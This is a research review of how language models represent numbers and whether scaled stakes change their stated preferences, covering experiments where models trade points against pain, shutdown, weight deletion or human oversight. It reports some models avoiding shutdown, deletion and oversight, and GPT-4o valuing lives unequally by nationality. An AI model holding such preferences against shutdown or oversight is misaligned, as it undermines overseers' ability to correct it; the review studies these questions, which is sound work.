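Models also process digits that aren't quantities, as in phone numbers, postcodes and product names. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that this affects how models judge numbers. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then tried to predict the ratings from the numbers' logarithmic difference and their edit distance (how many digits one must add, remove or replace to turn one number into the other). Logarithmic difference alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone 21 percent, and the two together 73 percent.

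Telling the models that the digits were integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it. In a more practical test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target chemical concentration of 785. The 791 tube is closer in value, but 685 is closer as a string because it differs from 785 by only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37 percent of the time with three-digit numbers and 47 percent with five-digit numbers, while GPT-4o chose it 0.02 and 0.4 percent of the time.

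This could matter for scope tests because researchers often vary the stake by adding zeros. As a string, 20000 is closer to 20, which is three edits away, than to 31857, which is five edits away. The bird survey's 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 differ only in their number of zeros, so their strings are about as similar as they can be for numbers of such different sizes. A model that relied on this similarity might give them similar ratings, though the GPT-4o result suggests that the effect is small in stronger models.

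### Other sentences, larger numbers and larger models

A probe that works on arithmetic questions may fail on a question about shutdown. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in tasks such as counting, comparing and adding. The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks, but each task placed it along largely different directions in the activations. Digits and number words also occupied separate regions.

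*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built around repeating waves usually recovered over 90 percent of numbers exactly in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Probes trained on such text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text. Researchers who probe a model during a scope test should therefore train the probe on sentences similar to those in the test.

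Most work on the spacing of numbers stops at 1,000, partly because many tokenizers give each number below that a single token. Štefánik and colleagues went up to 10^18 with a small Llama model and tried to recover all the tokens of a long number from the activation at its last token. They recovered the token just before the last with 99 percent accuracy, but the results worsened quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (a billion and above), which is well above a stake of 200,000. A general-purpose tool reached only about 50 percent accuracy on the same activations, so a probe may miss information about a number that the model still has.

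Wennberg and Henter found that all eight ALBERT models placed "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" in the right order. They also found round numbers in unusual positions, especially 100, so results for other numbers may not apply to the round ones that scope tests tend to use.

Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the largest models may differ. Fu and colleagues found the same repeating patterns in models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they mainly studied the vectors that models assign to number tokens before any further processing. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports near-perfect codes for numbers in several open models, but OLMo 2 32B did not follow the pattern.

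Zhu and colleagues could read a number from the activations at every later word in the question, but changing the activations at most of those words had almost no effect on the sum. They describe the number as memorised there rather than used. Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly uses its internal character count. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that count with the average activation for a different one, they changed whether the model started a new line. None of these studies changed a model's internal representation of a stake while the model was rating how bad an outcome would be.

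## Studies of model preferences that varied the stakes

Researchers who test models' preferences have mostly looked only at the models' answers. When those answers don't change as the stakes grow, whether misread numbers could be the reason therefore depends on which numbers the models were given and what kind of answer they had to give.

### Points against pain

Biologists have found that hermit crabs tolerate a stronger electric shock before leaving a good shell (about 17.7 volts) than a poor one (15 volts). *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models. In the game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The stated goal is to get as many points as possible, but picking 3 also brings momentary pain, ranked from 1 to 10 on a scale where 0 is no pain and 10 is the worst pain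 imaginable. In another version, picking 2 brings pleasure. The researchers also described the intensity in words, using eight grades that ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and to "exhilarating" for pleasure. Nine models played each version 50 times and had to reply with a single digit.

When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose the three points every time. On the numerical pain scale, six of them took the three points less often as the pain increased. Each step up the scale divided Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of taking the points by about 16 and GPT-4o's by about 5, so these models must have read and used the digits.

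Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at all ten levels. Models this large can surely distinguish 1 from 10, so misreading is an unlikely cause. The design of the game could explain the result, because avoiding the pain loses only one point. A model that would give up a point to avoid even the mildest pain will do so at every level, however much stronger its aversion to the higher levels. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training taught some of these models to avoid anything that sounds harmful, and they note that such a rule could hide a graded response to pain. Offering more points for the painful choice would show whether the models ever accept the pain, and at which levels.

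Words caused more trouble than digits. Command R+, a model from Cohere, chose pleasure over points most often when the pleasure was "extremely mild", but preferred the points when it was "mild". *Beyond Mimicry* describes the model as treating "extremely mild" as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". This description overstates the finding, which concerned one model's choices about pleasure.

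Results were also inconsistent at the top of the verbal scale. Command R+ switched from taking the points to avoiding pain as the pain grew towards "extremely intense", but took the points again when it was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in over three quarters of the games with "extremely intense" pain and in under a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues think the models did not register the intended order of the words. Claude 3 Opus also refused all 50 games with "extremely intense" pleasure, but this may have a different explanation, as one of its refusals mentioned addictive substances.

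Llama 3.1 405B took the points less often as the pain's numerical rating rose, but it took them at every level of pain described in words. If the researchers had used only words, they would have concluded that the intensity of the pain made no difference to this model. This is close to a demonstrated false negative, although a model could respond to a higher number for reasons other than valuing the larger stake.

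### Shutdown and deletion on a scale of 0 to 10

*Beyond Mimicry* used the same game with six outcomes that only an AI could face. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played it 50 times at each level from 0 to 10, again replying with a single digit. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome (54.2 percent) and classed only five (10.4 percent) as coherent. In four of those five, the "threshold" cases, the model switched abruptly at some level. In the other, the "adaptive" case, the change was gradual. The paper's introduction gives 8.3 percent as the coherent share because it leaves out the adaptive case, but the table of results supports 10.4 percent.

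No number on the scale was higher than 10, so trouble with large numbers can't explain the flat results. The models may still not have known what the numbers stood for. The appendix shows how the prompts defined the ends of each scale:

| Outcome | Level 0 | Level 10 | Models with a significant response (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the model's weights | No possibility | 100 percent chance | 5 |
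| Shutdown | No shutdown time | Longest shutdown imaginable | 4 |
| Restricted capabilities | No shutdown time | Longest shutdown imaginable | 4 |
| Reduced computing power | No reduction | Worst reduction imaginable | 4 |
| Human oversight | No oversight time | Longest oversight imaginable | 3 |
| Free time | No leisure time | Longest time block | 3 |

Only deletion has a clear unit, since each level adds ten percentage points to the risk. The meaning of a shutdown of 5 is much less clear. If the longest shutdown imaginable lasts forever, a 1 might already be very long, and a model could reasonably treat most levels alike. Deletion also produced three of the four threshold cases. The researchers suggest this is because deletion is so severe, but its clearer scale could also be the reason, and the experiment can't separate the two.

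The prompt about restricted capabilities reuses the wording for shutdown, so the labels at the ends of its scale describe the wrong outcome. Yet the only adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from this prompt. The model apparently responded to the number even though the labels didn't fit.

A combination could count as coherent without showing sensitivity to the size of the stake. Claude Opus 4.1's results for deletion fit a pattern of always taking the points at level 0 and never taking them at levels 1 to 10. It responded to whether there was a risk of deletion, but a 10 percent risk had the same effect as certain deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points up to level 4 and stopped at level 5, where the risk reaches 50 percent, so its choice depended on the size of the risk.

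The "weak" trade-off category includes some very large responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as the capability restriction increased, but the researchers classed this as weak because the change was not steady. Both of their coherent categories required that the share of choices never reverse direction from one level to the next. With 50 answers per level, reversals can easily happen by chance. If a model's true rate of taking the points fell evenly from 100 percent at level 0 to zero at level 10, the data would still show at least one reversal more than half the time. The level had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations, which is a more useful figure for a scope test.

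Results at level 0 can show whether a model is responding to the number or only to the topic. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown implies that it took the three points about 10 percent of the time at level 0, where there is no shutdown. In the game without any penalty, it took the points in all 50 of Keeling and colleagues' runs. The mere mention of shutdown seems to have deterred it, and the number had a much smaller effect. This looks like non-use of the number, since GPT-4o is unlikely to have misread a zero.

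A flat result can also come from collecting too few answers. To check whether models avoided bad outcomes only to keep earning points, the researchers told them that this was the final round. GPT-5's response to capability restriction was then no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had been protecting its future score. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16 per level, and they collected only 10 answers per level instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, even an unchanged effect would be expected to fall just short of significance.

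GPT-3.5 Turbo did not respond significantly to the level of any of the six outcomes. The early informal scope test of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, also got flat answers. Since the model was just as unresponsive to numbers from 0 to 10, there is little reason to attribute the earlier result to large numbers.

### Choosing between amounts

*Utility Engineering* asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

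P = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

To study amounts, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X could be lives in a particular country, animals of one species or the well-being of a particular person. For each good, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 100 to 1,000 lives adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Each of the 900 lives in the larger step therefore counts, on average, a tenth as much as each of the 90 in the smaller one.

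As the comparison of models A and B showed, such a fit cannot tell diminishing value from a compressed sense of number.

The close fit is also partly a result of selection, because the researchers left out the exchange rates of any good whose utilities fit the curve with a mean squared error above 0.05. If a model misread only some numerals, its utilities for a good would vary erratically and the good might be excluded, but smooth compression would pass this filter.

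Other results suggest that large models read the amounts reasonably well. In one experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which also describes how people discount the future. It would probably not have produced such an orderly pattern if it had misread the amounts.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, question phrasing, option labels or surrounding text. None of these checks was designed to vary how the amounts were written, so they provide little evidence about errors tied to one notation.

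#### Why compressed numbers can exaggerate a bias

The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers worked out such exchange rates by finding the amounts at which two goods have equal utility. If the two curves have the same slope a, this happens when

N₂/N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

The slope is in the denominator of the exponent, so a flatter curve produces a more extreme exchange rate. Halving a squares the rate.

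If GPT-4o compressed numbers when reading them, so that a hundredfold difference seemed like a tenfold one, this would halve a but leave the gap between b₁ and b₂ unchanged. A model with the same values that read the numbers correctly would then trade only about 3.2 American lives (the square root of 10) for one Japanese life. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o compresses numbers this much, but the example shows that poor number comprehension can make a modest preference between two groups look extreme, as well as hide a preference for larger stakes.

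#### When a model always picks A

Models sometimes chose the same letter even after the options were swapped. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices much better.

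That improvement shows that averaging is useful, but not that the model was indifferent. Yuchi and colleagues had found small models that nearly always chose the second of two numbers even though their activations contained enough information to tell which was larger. If a model did this with 100 and 1,000 lives, averaging would make it look indifferent between them, when it had actually failed to use the numbers.

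*Utility Engineering* also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions came close to the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Researchers could therefore probe the same model for both the size of a stake and its value, which would help show whether the curve flattens before or after the model reads the number.

### The same outcomes in a different format

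Hung compared two versions of the points game, one that graded outcomes with numbers and one that graded them with words. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work, criticism and the loss of memory between conversations. For each outcome, Hung estimated the level at which a model stopped taking the points. Averaged over the eight models, the results of the two versions had a correlation of 0.86 across the outcomes, so the notation probably had little influence on which outcomes the models tolerated most.

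The correlation is limited as evidence about scope because it compares the order of the outcomes, and two scales could agree on the order even if the models responded only weakly to the levels on both. For four of the outcomes, the scale varied a probability, delay, duration or count, which words for intensity cannot express properly. Hung also had to write the verbal prompts for favourable outcomes, because the original study had no wording for them.

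Changing the type of question mattered much more. When models chose between two described outcomes instead of playing the game, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical version of the game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that an error in the direction of the verbal scale could have produced the negative correlation, but that would not affect the 0.01 correlation. Since replacing digits with words made so little difference, misread digits are unlikely to be the main reason the game and the choices disagreed.

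Disagreements like this help explain why 87.6 percent of the variance between models did not carry over from one format to another. Hung calculates that a study with one format and one answer per question would reproduce only about 5 percent of the variance in a model's profile of preferences. For four outcomes, including deletion, the analysis found no difference between models that was consistent across formats. Deletion had produced the clearest thresholds in *Beyond Mimicry*.

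In one format, models had to state directly how much of one outcome they would trade for another. Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 96 percent of them. Giving the same answer to such varied questions suggests a default response or an unwillingness to trade one outcome for another. A researcher who saw only the zeros might mistake them for evidence that the models were indifferent to the outcomes.

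### The same amounts in a different setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the outcomes the same and changed the task around them. Five models chose between outcomes directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included gaining or owing sums from $1 to $100 million, an AI gaining 100 or 100,000 graphics processors, and the prevention of a death in each of seven world regions. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and the researchers saw the same general patterns when they repeated the experiment with immediate answers.

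The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the relative values changed much more. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one fitted utility by the other in every setting, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

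The amounts were the same in every setting, so misreading a numeral the same way each time can't explain these shifts. They must come from how the models valued the outcomes or turned those values into choices, unless the writing task also affected how the models read the numbers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of sums of money changed considerably when it was writing a Reddit post, because it gave more weight to debts.

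The size of the shift is harder to interpret. Every estimate has some error, so the largest of five ratios would exceed the smallest even if the setting had no effect. The researchers also set the utility of "no change" to zero, and dividing by a utility close to zero can greatly enlarge a small difference, which may be why the largest ratio was about 38 times the smallest at the 95th percentile. In a separate experiment on how models rank countries, they did compare the effect of the setting with ordinary noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting had a significant effect in 37 percent of comparisons, against 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the answers.

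The exchange rates in Trhlik and colleagues' study are ratios of utilities, while those in *Utility Engineering* are ratios of amounts. Trhlik and colleagues found that the utility of preventing a death, relative to that of a fixed sum of money, could nearly double from one setting to another. They describe this as a near doubling of the monetary value of a human life, but if the utility of money follows a logarithmic curve, doubling the utility can take far more than twice the money.

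These results mean that a slope measured by a scope test in one setting may not hold in another. A model could respond strongly to the number of shutdowns in a bare question but weakly while writing a news article, even if it can read the number equally well in both.

### Stakes as a reward for good work

A stated preference may also have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, appear to report the same writing experiment as the LessWrong post. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of further choices on average.

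They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or to translate a text from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the entries from the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes.

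| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Only the result for highly ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance (95 percent confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent). A larger gap between the two utilities made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

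Misreading is an unlikely explanation. The models had understood the outcomes well enough to choose between them consistently, and the drop in quality with harmful outcomes shows that they did not ignore what the prize would fund. The consistent choices are weaker evidence that the models understood the numbers, because a model could rank many of these outcomes by nationality, religion or species and pay little attention to how many lives were at stake. The experiment also compared outcomes that a model ranked high or low, which is different from increasing the amount of a single good.

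Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences are not desires that motivate the models. The results fit that conclusion, but a model that values the outcome could also produce them if it doesn't connect the outcome with the quality of its writing or doesn't believe that a sponsor will pay. A model can therefore rank 1,000 lives far above a lesser outcome when asked to choose, yet write equally good essays for both. An appeal for more effort works differently because it is an instruction, which developers train models to follow.

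## Ratings given one at a time and ratings given together

A model that rates a single outcome has to interpret a score such as 7 out of 10 without information about what else it might have to rate. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, by Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg, provides the clearest evidence that this makes ratings of different amounts more similar. It tested ten models on gains and losses of £0.20 to £12.

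In each question, the model was about to pick one of two shapes at random, with a 50 percent chance of winning (or losing) a stated sum and otherwise no change. It rated how it would feel if it won (or lost), from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. Marks and Vollberg used 20 sums and ran the whole set 30 times on each of nine post-trained models. They fitted the power curve introduced earlier to the ratings, separately for gains and losses. With an exponent ρ of 1, ratings grow in proportion to the sum, and with an exponent of 0 they don't grow at all. A gain ten times as large multiplies the rating by about 1.6 when ρ is 0.2 and by about 9.5 when ρ is 0.98.

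When each outcome had its own prompt, the nine models' exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini had the flattest ratings, with exponents of 0.03 or less, so it rated £12 at most 13 percent more strongly than £0.20.

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also did the task in two other ways. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 gains and losses, and the model replied with a list of ratings. Both models then repeated everything with a story about a trading app, in which they rated how they would feel if they found they owned a stock that had risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 percent.

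| Model and outcome | Each outcome alone | Earlier ratings in view | All outcomes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, money won | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, money lost | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, money won | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, money lost | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, stock up | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5, stock down | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, stock up | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
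| GPT-5 nano, stock down | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

The exponent rose at each step in every row. The middle column doesn't show how widely the runs differed. Some gave nearly proportional ratings, while others jumped to a high rating for small sums and stayed there. A likely reason is that the model has no earlier ratings to guide its first ones in a run. A run that starts by rating a £1 gain at 40 has only 10 points left for all larger gains.

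The tenth model was a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which had an exponent of about 0.07 when it rated outcomes one at a time. Flat ratings therefore don't seem to require post-training. This result is preliminary, because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment and the data come from an earlier version of the prompt.

### Why misreading is a poor explanation

Once both models could compare the same small amounts, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the amounts, so they can't have misread £12 as roughly equal to £0.20.

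The models' choices support this. In separate prompts, they chose between a gamble and a sure option, such as a 50 percent chance of £10 or a guaranteed £4. The gamble here has the higher expected value, or average payoff, at £5. Many of the choices were close. The table compares the exponents for isolated ratings with how often each model gambled when the gamble had the higher or the lower expected value.

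| Model | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Gambled when it was better | Gambled when it was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
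| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The first five models must have read the amounts well to choose this accurately. Their flat ratings can't be the values behind their choices either. If Kimi K2.5 valued gains as its isolated ratings suggest, a 50 percent chance of £10 would be worth no more to it than a sure sum x, where

0.5 × 10^0.2 = x^0.2

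This gives x = 10 × 0.5^5, or about 31 pence. A model with those values would turn down almost every gamble that offered only gains, but Kimi took the better gambles 94 percent of the time. Most models were somewhat cautious and usually took the sure option when the expected values were equal. Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict the choices from each model's own ratings. For isolated questions, formulas based on the sums of money predicted the choices better than the ratings did for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices no formula fitted well.

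The results for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the bad gambles, so it may have misread the amounts or not used them. Llama 4 Maverick's choices barely depended on expected value, although its ratings of losses had the highest exponent.

Gains and losses used the same numerals, so misreading them should have flattened the ratings for both equally. But Gemini 3 Flash had an exponent of 0.15 for gains and 0.35 for losses. It rated small gains at about 38 on average and large ones at about 50, the top of the scale. It rated small losses at about −10 on average and large ones at about −26, so its loss ratings had more room to grow.

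Response compression, where a model reads the amounts correctly but lacks reference points for the scale, explains these results better than misreading does. The end of the scale is only part of the cause, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve puts all gains between about 24 and 27 and leaves nearly half of the positive side unused.

It is harder to rule out that a model doesn't use the amount when it rates a single outcome. It could react to having won and largely ignore how much, and a list of sums might then draw its attention to the amounts. That would fit GPT-4o mini's nearly constant ratings well. It fits GPT-5.2 less well, because that model's ratings of gains given one at a time more than tripled between £0.20 and £12 on the fitted curve.

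### Do proportional ratings reveal a value?

A list may also make a model spread its ratings across the scale regardless of how it values the outcomes. GPT-5 nano's joint ratings are weak evidence of value because it often copied the amounts, which a model can do without valuing the outcomes. In 25 of its 30 runs with the list of sums, it returned the amount itself, rounded to a whole number, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. It did the same in 13 of 30 runs of the stock task.

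Kimi K2.5 did more than copy, since its curve for gains runs from 4.6 at £1 to about 50 at £12. It seems to have placed the largest gain at the top of the scale and fitted the others below it. If the list had stopped at £6, Kimi might have given £6 a rating of 50. Marks and Vollberg did not vary the range of the list, but they point out that range-frequency theory, which describes how people judge items in a set, predicts this kind of adjustment.

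Kimi used the sizes of the sums as well as their order. Ten of the 20 sums were £2 or less, so spacing the ratings evenly by rank would have put £2 near 25. Kimi's curve puts it at about 9, close to its proportional share of 8.3. This is further evidence against misreading. But a model that rated numbers in proportion to their size would do so for any list, whatever the numbers counted.

A list makes a model more likely to treat the ratings as a set. But ratings also became steeper when the model still answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers, so the change in format can't explain the whole effect.

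Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found evidence of response compression even when models aren't shown a list. They had five open models score texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was, and compared the scores with human judgements of pairs of texts. The models' scores bunched on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8.

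Asking the models to compare two texts at a time worked better. So did keeping the question about a single text and averaging over the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible score:

score = Σ s × P(s)

Suppose that for 20 shutdowns a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a score of 6 and 0.6 to a 7, while for 20,000 shutdowns it assigns 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8. Its most likely answer is 7 both times, but the average scores, weighted by probability, are 6.6 and 7.4. The difference can therefore disappear when the model picks a single score. Averaging recovers less when a model puts nearly all the probability on one score, as the larger Llama model tended to do.

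The choice of scale also affects ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three text-scoring tasks and varied only the format, range or sign of the rating scale. This changed normalised scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20 percent of texts into a different category. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), shifting the range of numbers lowered a model's average scores for the same answers by as much as 7.5 points on one benchmark. Marks and Vollberg used the same scale throughout, so their exponents might differ on a wider or unbounded scale.

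### How people respond

Marks and Vollberg adapted their task from a human experiment. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, analysed ratings from 56 people who played for real money over the same range of sums. The exponent was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for feelings just after the outcome. People rated the sums one after another and could remember earlier ones, so the closest comparison is with models that saw their earlier ratings. Those models had similar exponents for money, from 0.34 to 0.56.

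In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) showed that people can also give similar ratings to different numbers even when they read the numbers correctly. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score and knew that higher was better, but different groups had different information about the exam.

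| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students in the first row could not tell whether their number was good, just as a traveller may know exactly what $50 is and still not know whether it is a fair price for a hotel room abroad. The ratings in the last row are steeper partly because they express the students' opinion more clearly, and partly because learning that 1,400 is the best possible score is a reason to think better of the applicant.

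Hsee and colleagues attribute the flat answers in the bird survey to respondents having no idea how many bird deaths would be a lot. They predicted that the numbers would matter more if the same people valued all three. They also cite an experiment by Frederick and Fischhoff in which people were more sensitive to scale when they valued several sizes of a good than when each person valued only one.

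The evidence that comparison changes people's judgements is fairly solid, but some of the original estimates of the effect may have been too large. *Choice Bracketing revisited* repeated an experiment in which people offered salaries to two programmers, one with better grades and one who had written seven times as many programs. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. This difference disappeared when people saw both candidates, whereas in the original experiment people who saw both had offered more, on average, to the one who had written more programs.

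Comparing options doesn't necessarily reveal what people feel. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites research in which judging options together led people to reason more about quantities and rely less on feeling. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare outcomes can mispredict how they will feel when they experience only one. FORRT's replication record, also titled *Distinction Bias*, says a 2021 study partly confirmed this. The predicted gain in happiness from selling 160 books instead of 80 was larger among people who compared several sales figures than among people who each considered only one. The scenarios were imaginary, so neither group's answers show what people would have felt.

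### From pounds to shutdowns

Money was not a welfare stake for the models, which had nothing to gain from £12, and Marks and Vollberg do not treat the ratings as evidence that models feel anything. Money also scales in an obvious way, because twice as much buys about twice as much. People have written a great deal about what £10 is worth, but very little about how much worse 20,000 shutdowns are than 20.

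The range was also much narrower than in many scope tests. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, whereas a test that compares 20 with 20,000 covers a thousandfold difference, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models read long numerals. A model trained to give a particular answer about shutdown could also repeat it for every item in a list. If a model gave 20 and 20,000 shutdowns the same rating even when it saw both together, a lack of reference points would be a much less likely explanation.

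## Controls that separate misreading from indifference

If a model rates 20 and 20,000 shutdowns the same, a researcher can change one part of the test at a time and see whether the ratings start to differ. Eight such controls are available. Each can rule out some explanations for a flat result, but each can also mislead, so none is enough to show indifference.

No published study seems to have applied all eight controls to a model's preferences about its own treatment. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, came closest. They gave six models a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. The answers are not evidence about the models' own welfare, but Alexander and Kling checked whether each model responded to the price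 at all, which most preference studies do not do.

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 and the household earned $75,000. A researcher who had offered it a small and a large clean-up at the same price would have got a yes to both, and might have concluded that the size made no difference to it. Alexander and Kling regard the scope tests as uninformative for models that fail the price check. They had not yet swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", so a bias towards yes could explain the uniform answers.

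The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope comparison that the researchers could score. But to pass one of these tests, a model only had to value a region no less than the local watershed inside it, though the region was about 25 times larger. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimated payments for the region were 1.27, 0.97 and 0.87 times its payments for the watershed, depending on the policy (the ratios below 1 were not significantly lower than 1). People in the original survey also gave similar amounts for both areas, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.95. This may be because households care mostly about the water near their homes. Still, a control should measure how much the answers change with size, as well as whether they change in the right direction.

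### Checking that the model read the number

The simplest control is a comprehension question. Suppose the scope test uses 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 shutdowns and asks for a single whole number. In a fresh conversation, the researcher keeps the sentence about shutdowns but asks which band the number falls into, with 1 for anything under 100, 2 for 100 to 999, and so on. The model again replies with one digit, because writing several sentences would give it extra chances to work out the number. It should answer wrongly if it misreads the numbers, and correctly under the other three explanations.

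If all *n* answers are right, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). After sixty correct answers, the error rate could still be about 5 percent. This holds only if the researcher varies the numbers and the wording, since repeating one prompt mostly produces the same answer.

Answering the band question requires the number, so passing this comprehension question shows that the model had the number available when it needed it. Passing doesn't show that the model used the number in its rating. A model can answer the rating question without the number, for example by giving the same trained reply to anything about shutdown.

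Another control is to write the same quantity in several ways, such as 20,000, "twenty thousand" and 2 × 10^4, which can reveal whether the model misreads one of them. But notation can also affect tone. "2 × 10^4 shutdowns" looks like a physics problem, so the model may answer in a different role.

If the stake has a unit, the researcher can also switch to a smaller one, so that 20 hours of dull work becomes 1,200 minutes. This is risky because models can misjudge comparisons across units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. The models seemed to weigh two separate cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, rather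 than convert both quantities to one unit.

The clearest figures come from Qwen3-4B's comparisons of lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The true difference in length explained only 2 percent of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one answer, while the direction of the two cues explained 76 percent. When Sasaki and colleagues altered the parts of the activations that matched these cues, the answers shifted as predicted more often than when they altered the parts that matched the converted lengths.

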